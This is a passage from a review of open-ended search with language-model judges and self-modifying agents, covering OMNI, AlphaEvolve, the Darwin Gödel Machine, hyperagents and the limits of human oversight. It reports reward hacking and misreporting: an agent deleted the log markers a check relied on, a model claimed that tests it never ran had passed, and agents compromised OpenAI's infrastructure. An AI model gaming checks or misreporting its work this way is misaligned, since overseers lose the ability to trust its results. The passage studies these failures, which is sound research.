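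*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used language models to decide what an agent should practise next. Earlier methods favour tasks with high learning progress, meaning that the agent's success rate on them is changing. This avoids tasks that are far too hard, but an agent can keep making progress on trivial variations, such as arranging cutlery in slightly new ways. OMNI lists what the agent can already do and asks the model which of the other tasks people would find interesting. If the model labels a task boring, the program multiplies that task's chance of selection by 0.001.

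The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 boring ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. They then tried BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and a simulated kitchen in which the model proposed new tasks itself. The figures are medians over ten runs:

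| Setting | Tasks chosen at random | Learning progress only | Learning progress and a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks learned | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, tasks learned | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen, tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In the first two settings, the model judge did almost as well as an "oracle" that the researchers had built to identify interesting tasks. The model could therefore apply the researchers' idea of what is boring, but no panel of human raters judged the tasks, so other people may not share that idea. The kitchen comparison favours OMNI because the other two methods drew their tasks from random sequences of up to ten conditions, many of them too hard to learn. The model may have helped mainly by proposing easier tasks.

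In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) also let the language model create the environment. The model reads some earlier tasks and proposes a new one, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. It then writes the program for the simulated world, including the reward. In response to a second request, the model judges whether the task is interestingly different from the most similar ones in the archive, and the system discards it if not. An agent trains on each accepted task, and more code written by the model checks whether the agent succeeded. If the agent fails, the model revises the task a limited number of times before the system stores it as a failure.

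In one run, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the judge rejected one. Faldor and colleagues also compared the full system with one version without an archive and one without the judgement of interest. The full system produced a wider range of tasks, but that comparison skipped the training, assumed that agents could solve every task, and had only three runs per version. They report a p-value below 0.05 from a Mann-Whitney test, but an exact two-sided test comparing three runs with three others can't give a value below 0.1. The significance must depend on an approximation, a one-sided test or some pooling of the results.

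The full system also did better on a measure of progress, this time with real training and five runs per version. The measure counts tasks that are suitably difficult, that an agent eventually solves and that a language model judges interesting. Language models had also chosen the tasks for their interest, so a high score partly shows that the models' judgments were consistent. Fifty people helped check the system, but they judged only whether agents had completed their tasks, not whether the tasks were interesting. They agreed with the automatic success check 72.7 per cent of the time.

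### Scoring stories and poems

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) checked a model's judgments more closely against human opinion in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*. They used MAP-Elites to evolve short texts, which language models both wrote and judged. The program shows a model some existing texts and has it write a similar one. It then asks a model whether the new text is a good example of what the user wanted, and calculates a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It uses a similar question to assign the text to a cell, for example by placing it on a scale from a happy to a tragic ending.

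The researchers evolved opinions about eating vegetables and stories about a spy and a politician, with 2,000 iterations per run. By the models' own scores, the method beat four simpler ones, including a search for quality alone and repeated use of one fixed prompt. A later test used GPT-4 to write and grade poems in five genres and five tones. The evolved collection scored 130, against 76 for the same number of poems written independently. GPT-4's grades for a given poem never differed by more than one point out of ten, but this consistency doesn't show that its judgment of poetry was good.

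Co-authors and colleagues then rated samples of the opinions and stories without knowing which method had produced them:

| Method | Human score for quality and diversity | Human quality rating | Human–model agreement | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | 0.772 | 3.900 | 0.833 | 0.800 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.767 | 4.133 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| Search for quality alone | 0.650 | 3.533 | 0.633 | 0.733 |

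For the texts from the quality-diversity search, people agreed with the model slightly more often than with each other (0.833 against 0.800). These rates measure agreement about the kind of text, such as romance or horror, not its quality. They are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 texts per method, so the difference may come from a single text. By human judgement, the evolved collection was barely better overall than the texts from the fixed prompt, which had higher average quality.

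The choice of scale also caused problems. When Bradley and colleagues asked for variation in whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories concentrated on the hero and neglected the relationship between the two characters, which the judge had not been asked to assess.

These experiments with language models date from 2023 and 2024, so we can't tell from their agreement rates how well later models would do. In the more recent Picbreeder experiment, Earle and colleagues still found the human archive more evocative and diverse than the ones their models produced.

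### How a search enlarges a judge's errors

A judge that agrees with people on most candidates can still be a poor target for a search. The search keeps the candidates that score highest, which can include ones the judge overrates as well as good ones. The more candidates a search examines, the larger the judging errors it can find.

Suppose that people would rate a large set of pictures at 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A model judge gives each picture the human rating plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow a bell curve, the judge's scores have a correlation of about 0.89 with human opinion, which would normally seem very good. The second and third columns below show what happens on average when a program keeps only the top-scoring picture:

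| Pictures examined | Judge's score for the winner | Human rating of the winner | Chance that the set contains a flawed picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 79.0 | 73.2 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 84.4 | 77.6 | over 99.9% |

The judge's errors average zero across all the pictures, but it overrates the winner by an amount that grows from about 3 points to about 7. The search is still worthwhile in this case because people also like the later winners more.

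The last column adds a rarer and more serious error. Suppose one picture in 1,000 has a texture that makes the judge give it 99, though people would rate it 20. The overall correlation is still about 0.85. A flawed picture will rarely appear among ten pictures, but one is almost certain to win among 10,000. An evolutionary search would then breed from it, so the texture could spread through the population.

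Bradley and colleagues saw signs of this in their texts. The model's quality scores mostly followed human ratings, but the correlation dropped among texts that scored between 0.995 and 1. They suspect that some texts had phrasings that raised the model's score but didn't appeal to people. The search for quality alone kept the 100 texts that the model scored highest and wrote new ones from them, yet people rated its results at 3.533, below the 4.133 for texts from the fixed prompt. The samples were small, and the search may have become repetitive because it built on its own texts, whatever the scoring method. Still, selecting texts that the model scored highly didn't guarantee that people would like them.

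Zhang and colleagues expect the same of the model they use to judge how interesting tasks are. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In their main experiments the judge only filtered a fixed list of tasks, which gave the search few chances to exploit it. They warn that training a task generator to meet the judge's criteria could eventually make the judge's judgments useless.

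### Retraining the judge on fresh ratings

One remedy is to show people what the search has found and retrain the judge on their answers. Christiano and colleagues tested this by comparing reward models trained throughout a run with models trained only on comparisons collected at the start. The early comparisons captured only part of what makes good play in the table-tennis game Pong. An agent trained with the second kind of model sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. Ding and colleagues found a similar benefit on the robot arm. With the same number of judgements, the final archive scored 56.4 when they spread the judgements over four rounds and 31.8 when they collected them all before the search.

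Both of those comparisons used simulated answers. Zhang and colleagues propose doing the same for interest, by having people evaluate the judge's output as often as necessary, but did not test this proposal.

Retraining takes much less human time than judging everything. Christiano and colleagues got feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's behaviour. People answered in three to five seconds on average, and the tasks took 30 minutes to five hours of human time. For a typical Atari game, the researchers estimated about $36 for labels at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing, so human time was already the larger expense.

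The hours of human judging add up quickly when each comparison takes longer. At ten minutes per comparison, which might be reasonable for two long programs, 700 comparisons would take 117 hours, or almost three working weeks. The 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game would take more than 900 hours.

The number of comparisons needed also depends on how long the search runs. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons less and less often, halving the rate each time the number of training steps doubled. On that schedule, if the second million steps require 100 comparisons, the next two million require another 100, and so do the four million after that. This makes sense when an agent is settling into one way of playing. But an open-ended search is supposed to keep producing unfamiliar things, and old comparisons may be a poor guide to them. If the search needs new comparisons at a constant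 rate, the same three periods would require 100, 200 and 400.

People also need to review the right candidates. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most, though on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. This method also can't reveal an error that all three models share, because they would agree about it. Bradley and colleagues suggest combining different models in the hope that they have different blind spots. People could also look at the top scorers, where a search is most likely to have collected the judge's mistakes. In the example with the flawed texture, a person who rated 30 randomly chosen pictures would miss the flaw 97 per cent of the time, while a person who looked only at the winner among 10,000 would almost certainly see it.

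## Developers' accounts of systems that evolve programs and agents

A search that evolves programs often needs no model of human taste, because a computer can run each program and measure the result. Several developers have built such searches, using language models to change the programs. Most of the evidence about people's role in these searches comes from the developers' own papers, which describe the systems in detail but seldom test how much people contribute.

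### How AlphaEvolve searches for programs

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, had a language model repeatedly rewrite one short Python function and kept the versions that scored well. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a certain grid with no three on a line. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe its larger successor in *AlphaEvolve*. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of hundreds of lines using thousands of language-model samples, whereas FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples. AlphaEvolve can also spend hours evaluating one candidate, while FunSearch needed a score within about 20 minutes.

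A user gives AlphaEvolve a starting program, an evaluation function and, if they like, background material such as equations or research papers. The starting program can be crude, but it has to run, and the user marks the parts that may change. The evaluation function runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. For a problem about large networks of points and lines, it might have the candidate build a network, check that the network obeys the rules, and return its size. The system then repeats five steps:

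1. It draws a parent program from the archive, along with other programs as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs, their scores and the user's background material into a prompt.
3. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the evaluation function on the new program. The user can set easy tests that a program must pass before it reaches the slower ones.
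5. The system stores promising programs in the archive with their scores.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, names MAP-Elites and island models as two ways of organising the archive. Island models evolve several populations side by side. Both methods preserve programs that differ in features such as length or complexity, even if they aren't the best overall.

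Novikov and colleagues say that the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". The computer is both innovator and selector. The person mainly writes the rule for what counts as good, which the designers of interactive systems used to do out of the user's sight.

Each run therefore has a fixed goal, and the search is open-ended only in the loose sense that its programs can take forms nobody anticipated. On over 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75 per cent of the time and improved on it about 20 per cent of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than an algorithm from 1969 requires. Google used AlphaEvolve to schedule work in its data centres and to speed up the training of the language model that the system runs on.

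AlphaEvolve relies on automatic scoring, which rules out tasks that need manual experiments. It can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to put in a formula, such as a program's simplicity, but a long search may then find programs that score well because of the model's grading errors.

### What mathematicians contributed

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how experts used AlphaEvolve. The team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, tried it on 67 problems. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, but decisions made during preparation had a large effect.

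The team first chose which problems to attempt. Most were problems that involve finding an object with some extreme property, such as a very dense packing, because AlphaEvolve can score an object but can't prove that no better one exists. The team also decided what kind of program to evolve. When they only wanted a good object, they evolved search programs and gave each a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. When they wanted a pattern they could understand, they asked for one program that worked at every size of the problem. In some of these cases they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small sizes, which led to more general programs.

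Writing a good evaluator also took some thought. In one problem, the goal is to find cylinders that all touch one another. A score that counts touching cylinders doesn't improve when two of them move from 5 units apart to 0.01, since they still don't touch. Georgiev and colleagues based the score on distances instead, and the search became faster and more successful. They also had to guard against programs that exploited gaps in an evaluator's checks.

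The effect of a hint is clearest in their work on Nikodym sets, which are defined on a finite grid of q × q points with its own definition of a straight line. A set of points is a Nikodym set if every point in the grid lies on some line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to use as few points as possible. When q is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q. After the researchers told it that the better size was possible, but not how to reach it, it immediately found sets that left out some fraction of q^(3/2) points, and it eventually matched the known size.

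With q = 10,201 (the square of 101), q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about 1,030,000. If we ignore constant factors, the search that was given the hint excluded about 11 times as many points as the search without it. But the hint came from a published result, and for an open problem nobody can tell the program with confidence what size to aim for.

Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, but they give no figures. They also say that their prompting improved with practice, so part of the advantage may have come from experience with the system rather than from mathematical knowledge.

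Experts also had to interpret the results and check whether they were right. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is again to use few points. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found new sets, and Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, proposed proofs and formulas for their size. The researchers compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. Once, they also had AlphaProof, another Google system, turn the proof into a form that a computer can check line by line.

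This chain of checks broke down in four dimensions. The proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand. They did the same in five dimensions. The automatic checks therefore failed on the harder results, where mistakes are also hardest for a person to spot. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* states the general rule that a mathematical result needs either a proof a computer can confirm or an expert to certify it.

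For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built a construction from complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The mathematicians simplified the surfaces by hand, added a probabilistic argument, and arrived at a better construction. They still call AlphaEvolve's version a great starting point.

Georgiev and colleagues write in their abstract that such searches can "autonomously discover mathematical constructions", and in their conclusion that the best results came from combining human expertise with computing power. Both statements can be true if the search is autonomous only after an expert has set up the problem and before someone has to interpret the answer.

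### How users follow a run

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the users were close collaborators of the system's developers. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave AlphaEvolve, with a new interface, to 11 outside mathematicians for three months. The participants created more than 2,300 experiments, about 210 each, or more than two a day.

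Users looked at a new experiment several times on the first day, mainly to make sure it was running, then checked it daily or waited several days. A run can produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them over 1,000 lines long, so reading them was impractical. Users relied instead on the graph of scores, pictures of the objects the programs had built, and short summaries written by a language model. This is a sensible way to judge a mathematical object, which someone can check without knowing how a program found it, but it would be a much weaker check on software that people intend to use.

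Many of the 2,300 experiments were revisions of earlier ones. One participant was trying to cover a set of points with as few planes as possible, but the score changed only when a whole plane became unnecessary. The participant and a member of the development team worked out how to give partial credit for covering almost everything while keeping the penalty for missed points high. Bäuerle and colleagues call this process "intentmaking", because users find out what they want by seeing what the system does with their first attempt. The head nurse likewise discovered her requirements only when a timetable broke them.

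Users no longer have to write the evaluation function, because a configuration assistant, also a language model, drafts it and the starting program from a short description. AlphaEvolve can't change the evaluation function during a run, but this protects the user only if the draft was right, and some participants rarely wrote code. One reported that when asked to change one function, the assistant sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code". Another had only just learned that users could edit the code by hand. To reduce the risk, the interface offers a quick test run and a second model that checks for known loopholes. Participants still often found that runs that seemed to be going well were exploiting flaws in the evaluation function.

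Bäuerle and colleagues work for the company that built AlphaEvolve, and participants in their study could ask its developers for help throughout. The study had no comparison group and could count only the errors that people noticed. Adam Zsolt Wagner co-authored all three AlphaEvolve papers discussed here, so their agreement about the value of experts is not independent confirmation.

People supply much the same input to later systems. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, which describes the commercial version, customers supply working code and the metrics to improve. An open-source successor, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems, and did better than two other open-source systems on six of nine given the same budget. These comparisons show that the method works outside Google, but they don't vary the human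 contribution.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves programs for other tasks, a self-modifying agent improves its own code. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel Machine, which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) tests each change instead.

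The system starts with an archive containing one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive and uses a fixed prompt to get a language model to suggest one improvement to the agent's general coding ability. The prompt includes the parent's code, a record of the parent's attempt at a programming task, and the hidden tests and their results. The parent then makes the improvement by editing a copy of its own code. The system tests this copy, the child, on a set of programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works.

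On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks, this raised the score from 0.140 to 0.380 on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 0.142 to 0.307 on the full set. The method suits coding because getting better at writing code, unlike getting better at writing poetry, should also make an agent better at editing itself. People also wrote the prompt that asks for improvements with coding in mind, and the agents can't change it.

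### Agents that edit the editing procedure

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed that restriction. (Jenny Zhang also led the work on OMNI.) A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which edits the code of both. The meta agent can therefore change how its descendants will make changes. Its first instruction is only to "modify any part of the codebase", and it can read earlier agents in the archive and their results.

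The choice of parents stays outside the agents' control. The program first averages the scores of the three best agents in the archive to get a midpoint, α_mid. An agent with score α and n working children then receives the weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − α_mid))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all agents' weights. If the midpoint is 0.6, an agent that scores 0.6 and already has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that scores 0.5 and has no children gets a weight of 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, so it is almost three times as likely to become a parent despite its lower score. The rule favours agents with high scores, but also those with few children.

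On coding, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had, from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full Polyglot benchmark. Zhang and colleagues then tried two other tasks together. In the first, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the second, it had to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and the final test asked for rewards that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The researchers ran each version five times for 100 iterations and removed one ingredient at a time:

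| Version | Paper review: median (95% interval) | Robot reward: median (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents with the original meta agent making every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
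| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

The full version did better than both reduced versions, which suggests that the editable meta agent and the archive each helped. But with only five runs, the evidence is weaker than the medians suggest. The interval for the version without an archive implies that at least one of its runs reached about 0.56 on paper review, so an archive can't be necessary. Zhang and colleagues report p-values below 0.05 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, but, as with OMNI-EPIC, there are too few runs for an exact two-sided test to give such a value. With five pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0625.

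The initial agent scored zero on paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early progress came from learning that format.

The two rows for the Darwin Gödel Machine are the most informative about the human role. Adapting its prompt by hand raised the median paper-review score from 0.0 to 0.590, which roughly measures the value of the engineers' work. Full hyperagents scored higher without that work, though their lead over the adapted version was not statistically significant. The agents had taken over the adaptation that people used to do for each new task. People still supplied the standard of success, since the paper-review score measures agreement with past human decisions.

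### Carrying the editing skill to a new task

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the agents had learned something general about improving agents. They gave hyperagents from the runs on paper review and robot rewards a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. The meta agent could edit the task agent but not itself, so the test measured a skill it already had. After 50 iterations, the best task agents made by the transferred hyperagents scored a median of 0.630, while the best made by the initial hyperagent scored 0.0.

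The transferred hyperagents had also scored 0.0 on grading at the start, so they didn't come with a ready-made grader. To see which part mattered, the researchers transferred the meta agent and the task agent separately. The meta agent, which contains the procedure for making changes, gave a gain of 0.620 on its own, compared with 0.100 for the task agent. The transferred meta agents kept records of how each version had performed and notes on what to try next, without being told to.

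Here too the zero came from answers in the wrong format, so the gap of 0.630 overstates the difference in grading skill. It does show that the transferred meta agents could find and fix the format problem, which the original one mostly failed to do in 50 attempts. Their advantage was largely speed. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents edit themselves and ran the search for 200 iterations, it reached 0.610 starting from the initial agent and 0.640 starting from transferred ones, which was not a significant difference.

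The team also started one search from a grader that people had designed. Its score on the test tasks rose from 0.670 to 0.700 after the search, and its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that these results show self-accelerating improvement. They say that progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, perhaps because the tasks and the scoring never changed.

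### What the agents cannot edit

Even a hyperagent runs inside an outer process that it can't rewrite. Zhang and colleagues list the parts on each side of this boundary:

| Part of the system | Can the agents edit it? |
|---|---|
| Prompts and control flow | Yes |
| Tools and the code that reads a model's output | Yes |
| Memory and logging | Yes |
| Error handling | Yes |
| Number and arrangement of language-model calls and retries | Yes, within a time limit for each iteration |
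| Evaluator and task data | No |
| Underlying language model | No |
| Total number of iterations | No |
| Parent selection | No, except in one preliminary test |

They held these parts constant for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable. A person who controls the outer process can still decide what the search rewards and when it ends, even if the agents' code is hard to follow.

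In the preliminary test, the newest agent could also rewrite the rule for selecting parents, which started as random choice. In every run, agents soon replaced it with a version of a standard method that gives a bonus to rarely tried options, and the search did not collapse. Averaged over paper review and robot rewards, the median test score was 0.491 with the editable rule, 0.428 with random selection throughout and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. The differences were not significant, so the test doesn't show that giving up control of selection would improve the search. Zhang and colleagues propose letting agents edit more of the outer process in future, including the evaluation and eventually the environment in which the agents run.

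### What "human oversight" specified

The safeguards in the hyperagent experiments were mostly technical. The agents' code ran in isolated containers with limited time, memory and computing power and no general internet access. The agents could not access the test tasks. The researchers recorded prompts, tool calls, code changes, failures and results, and published the logs so that others could audit them.

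Zhang and colleagues add that "human oversight is maintained throughout all experiments". They don't specify who watched the runs, what those people read, how often they looked or what would have made them intervene. Their statement could describe anything from studying every code change to checking each morning that the program was still running. The published algorithm has no step where a person approves an agent, and the paper doesn't report anyone stopping a run.

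The comparison on paper review and robot rewards covered five versions of the system, each run five times for 100 iterations. At one new agent per iteration, that makes 2,500 agents. If a person spent 20 minutes reading each agent's code changes, reading them all would take over 830 hours, or about 21 working weeks. The agents worked much faster. In one run, a hyperagent stored a note that its latest version had become far too lenient in reviewing papers, and less than three minutes later it stored another note describing its correction.

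An auditor could sample the logs instead, or read only the agents with unusual scores. Notes like these would help because they explain each change in plain language. But the agent under review writes them, and the agents may edit their own memory and logging. An audit would therefore need a record made by the outer process, and the paper doesn't list the logs among the fixed parts.

Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could "evolve far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret", and that safeguards such as sandboxes may become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable. They did not measure how quickly anyone could audit their agents, so this is a forecast. Their figures make the forecast plausible even for small experiments, at least if auditing means reading everything.

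### How much research the laboratories hand to their systems

The companies that train the largest language models also use them to do research on the next ones. These systems don't necessarily keep an archive or breed agents, but they raise the same question of who chooses the work and who checks it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices.

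An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays is almost 25 hours. A researcher who spent one hour a day checking that work would have about two and a half minutes for each hour an agent had run. The 3.1 figure measures time, not results, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace.

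OpenAI also reports that, over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This is the closest any of these accounts comes to measuring the human role directly, but the figure combines guidance, such as supplying a missing detail, with oversight, such as stopping a serious mistake. It also excludes failed tasks and relies on an AI classifier to identify the successful ones.

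According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of the text that agents produced, which is consistent with this claim, though a short plan can determine a great deal of later work.

OpenAI reports a case in which people did stop their systems. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with tighter restrictions. On 7 August it added restrictions for Astra, its most capable model at the time. In the following week, the computing power used for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Use for other models rose enough to offset about 85 per cent of that decline, so restricting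 one model mostly moved the work to others. The staff controlled the outer process and could act on it without understanding every agent, but they acted after the damage had occurred.

Anthropic, a rival laboratory, disclosed the share of its code that its model Claude writes in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives one figure, while The Decoder's headline on the same publication puts the share at over 90 per cent, so even a single company's figure may depend on what one counts. Neither figure measures how often a person intervened, and a company where a model writes more of the code could still have people review more of that code than a company where it writes less.

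OpenAI and Anthropic both measured their own work and have a commercial interest in how capable their systems appear. Their figures can't show which company has automated more of its research or supervises it more closely, because one counts running time and interventions and the other counts code.

Anthropic says that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code. Suppose a project once took 80 hours of writing code and 20 hours of reviewing it. If writing becomes ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours, 20 of which are review. Any further large saving has to come from the review. The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic has outlined, in which progress stalls, efficiency keeps rising while people keep control of the direction, or systems improve themselves fully. Anthropic says it is on the second path.

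## Case reports of searches that exploited their evaluators

Even an evaluator that agents can't edit, like the one in the hyperagent experiments, may not measure what its designer wanted. A search can then raise its score without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. They have reported cases since the 1990s, often explaining how someone discovered them.

### Four cases from digital evolution

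Several anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* are about reward hacking. In one, Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This score produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but also some tall towers that scored well by standing still.

Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some very tall creatures now scored almost ten times as much as before. When he watched them, he saw a heavy "head" on a long pole toppling over, which swung the foot of the pole into the air. A 70 cm pole that turns upside down lifts its foot 70 cm, ten times the height of a 7 cm jump. He could tell from the scores which creatures to check, but not that they were toppling, because a very good jumper could have scored the same.

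In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, using a score that rewarded low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt became suspicious, found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and then checked the physics simulator. Some programs applied a force too large for the simulator to store, and the number rolled over to zero. (For example, adding 1 to 65,535, the largest whole number that 16 bits can store, gives 0.) As a result, programs that would have wrecked the aircraft received a perfect score.

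GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving it and scores each candidate by the tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has no elements out of order.

In another GenProg experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched a target stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates received perfect scores at the same time. The researchers read the programs and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring function gave full marks whenever it had no target for comparison. Most of the candidates with perfect scores had only benefited from this deletion, so reading one of them would have shown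 that it was broken but not why it scored so well.

Charles Ofria's case differs because a second set of measurements revealed the fault. He was studying how digital organisms withstand mutations and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. His system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates in the main population stayed constant at first but later began to rise.

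Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population. From the test results alone, his original method would have appeared to work. When he varied the inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up replication, so one that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing. Ofria finally tracked replication rates along each lineage in the main population and removed any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

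### A perfect score in the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) reports a case in which an agent's edit to its own code disabled a check. The language model inside the agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes made up tool calls when it had a lot of text to process. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any of them. The researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for agents that avoided this.

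Each agent attempted three programming tasks. The agent's code put special markers in its log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each task, an agent could earn one point for avoiding imitation and then another for using tools every time it called the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks, up to a maximum of 2.

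In 150 iterations, agent 96 reached 1.67, which could mean full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It did this by removing the log markers that the check relied on, despite an instruction not to change them, and had not solved the problem. Anyone who chose by score would have preferred agent 114 to agent 96, which had made real progress.

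The published code change shows the fault, but a quick reader could miss it. The agent replaced the markers with a structured record of each tool's name, input and result, and its comment in the code mentions only the change of format. To someone who didn't know how the check worked, this would look like tidying, and it may have been, since the code doesn't show why the model made the edit. Zhang and colleagues don't say what first made them suspicious, but they could trace the perfect score to a particular edit because the archive recorded each agent's changes.

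They had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation seemed to be motivated mainly by interest in how its scorer worked. Hiding the scorer may therefore help, but agent 114 defeated a check whose code it could not read, because it could still edit the log the check relied on.

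### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in their mathematical work with AlphaEvolve. It arose partly from verifiers that checked a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks 11 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) would pass because it equals zero at all 11 points, even though it is negative everywhere between them and falls to −1 at each midpoint. A verifier that checked 21 points would reject this function but still accept −sin²(20πx).

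Other reported failures include searches that exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models and searches that drifted towards trivial solutions. The account doesn't explain how each kind was noticed, so it is better evidence that these failures happen than of how to catch them.

Bäuerle and colleagues give more detail about how people noticed such exploits. One participant reported a program that had created its own type of list and redefined "length", so an evaluator that measured the list's length would receive whatever number the program supplied. Besides looking at pictures of the results, some participants could judge them against a rough idea of a plausible answer. They also used second measures, such as the best score among candidates that broke no rules.

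The interface automatically checks for known loopholes before a run starts. Vesper, a system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), also checks during the run. A separate agent reads the code of every candidate that passes evaluation, and candidates it flags can't become parents, so a detected exploit doesn't spread.

The inspecting agent will make mistakes too. If it had a 95 per cent chance of catching each exploit, independently of the others, and a long run produced 100 exploits, the chance of missing at least one would be over 99 per cent. A candidate that got through could then produce many descendants with the same fault. Automatic inspection can greatly reduce the number of candidates a person needs to read, but someone should still read the ones with the best scores.

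### Unwanted change in self-evolving agents

An agent can also improve at its task while losing a property that nobody measured. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They looked for it in agents that changed their own language model, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows).

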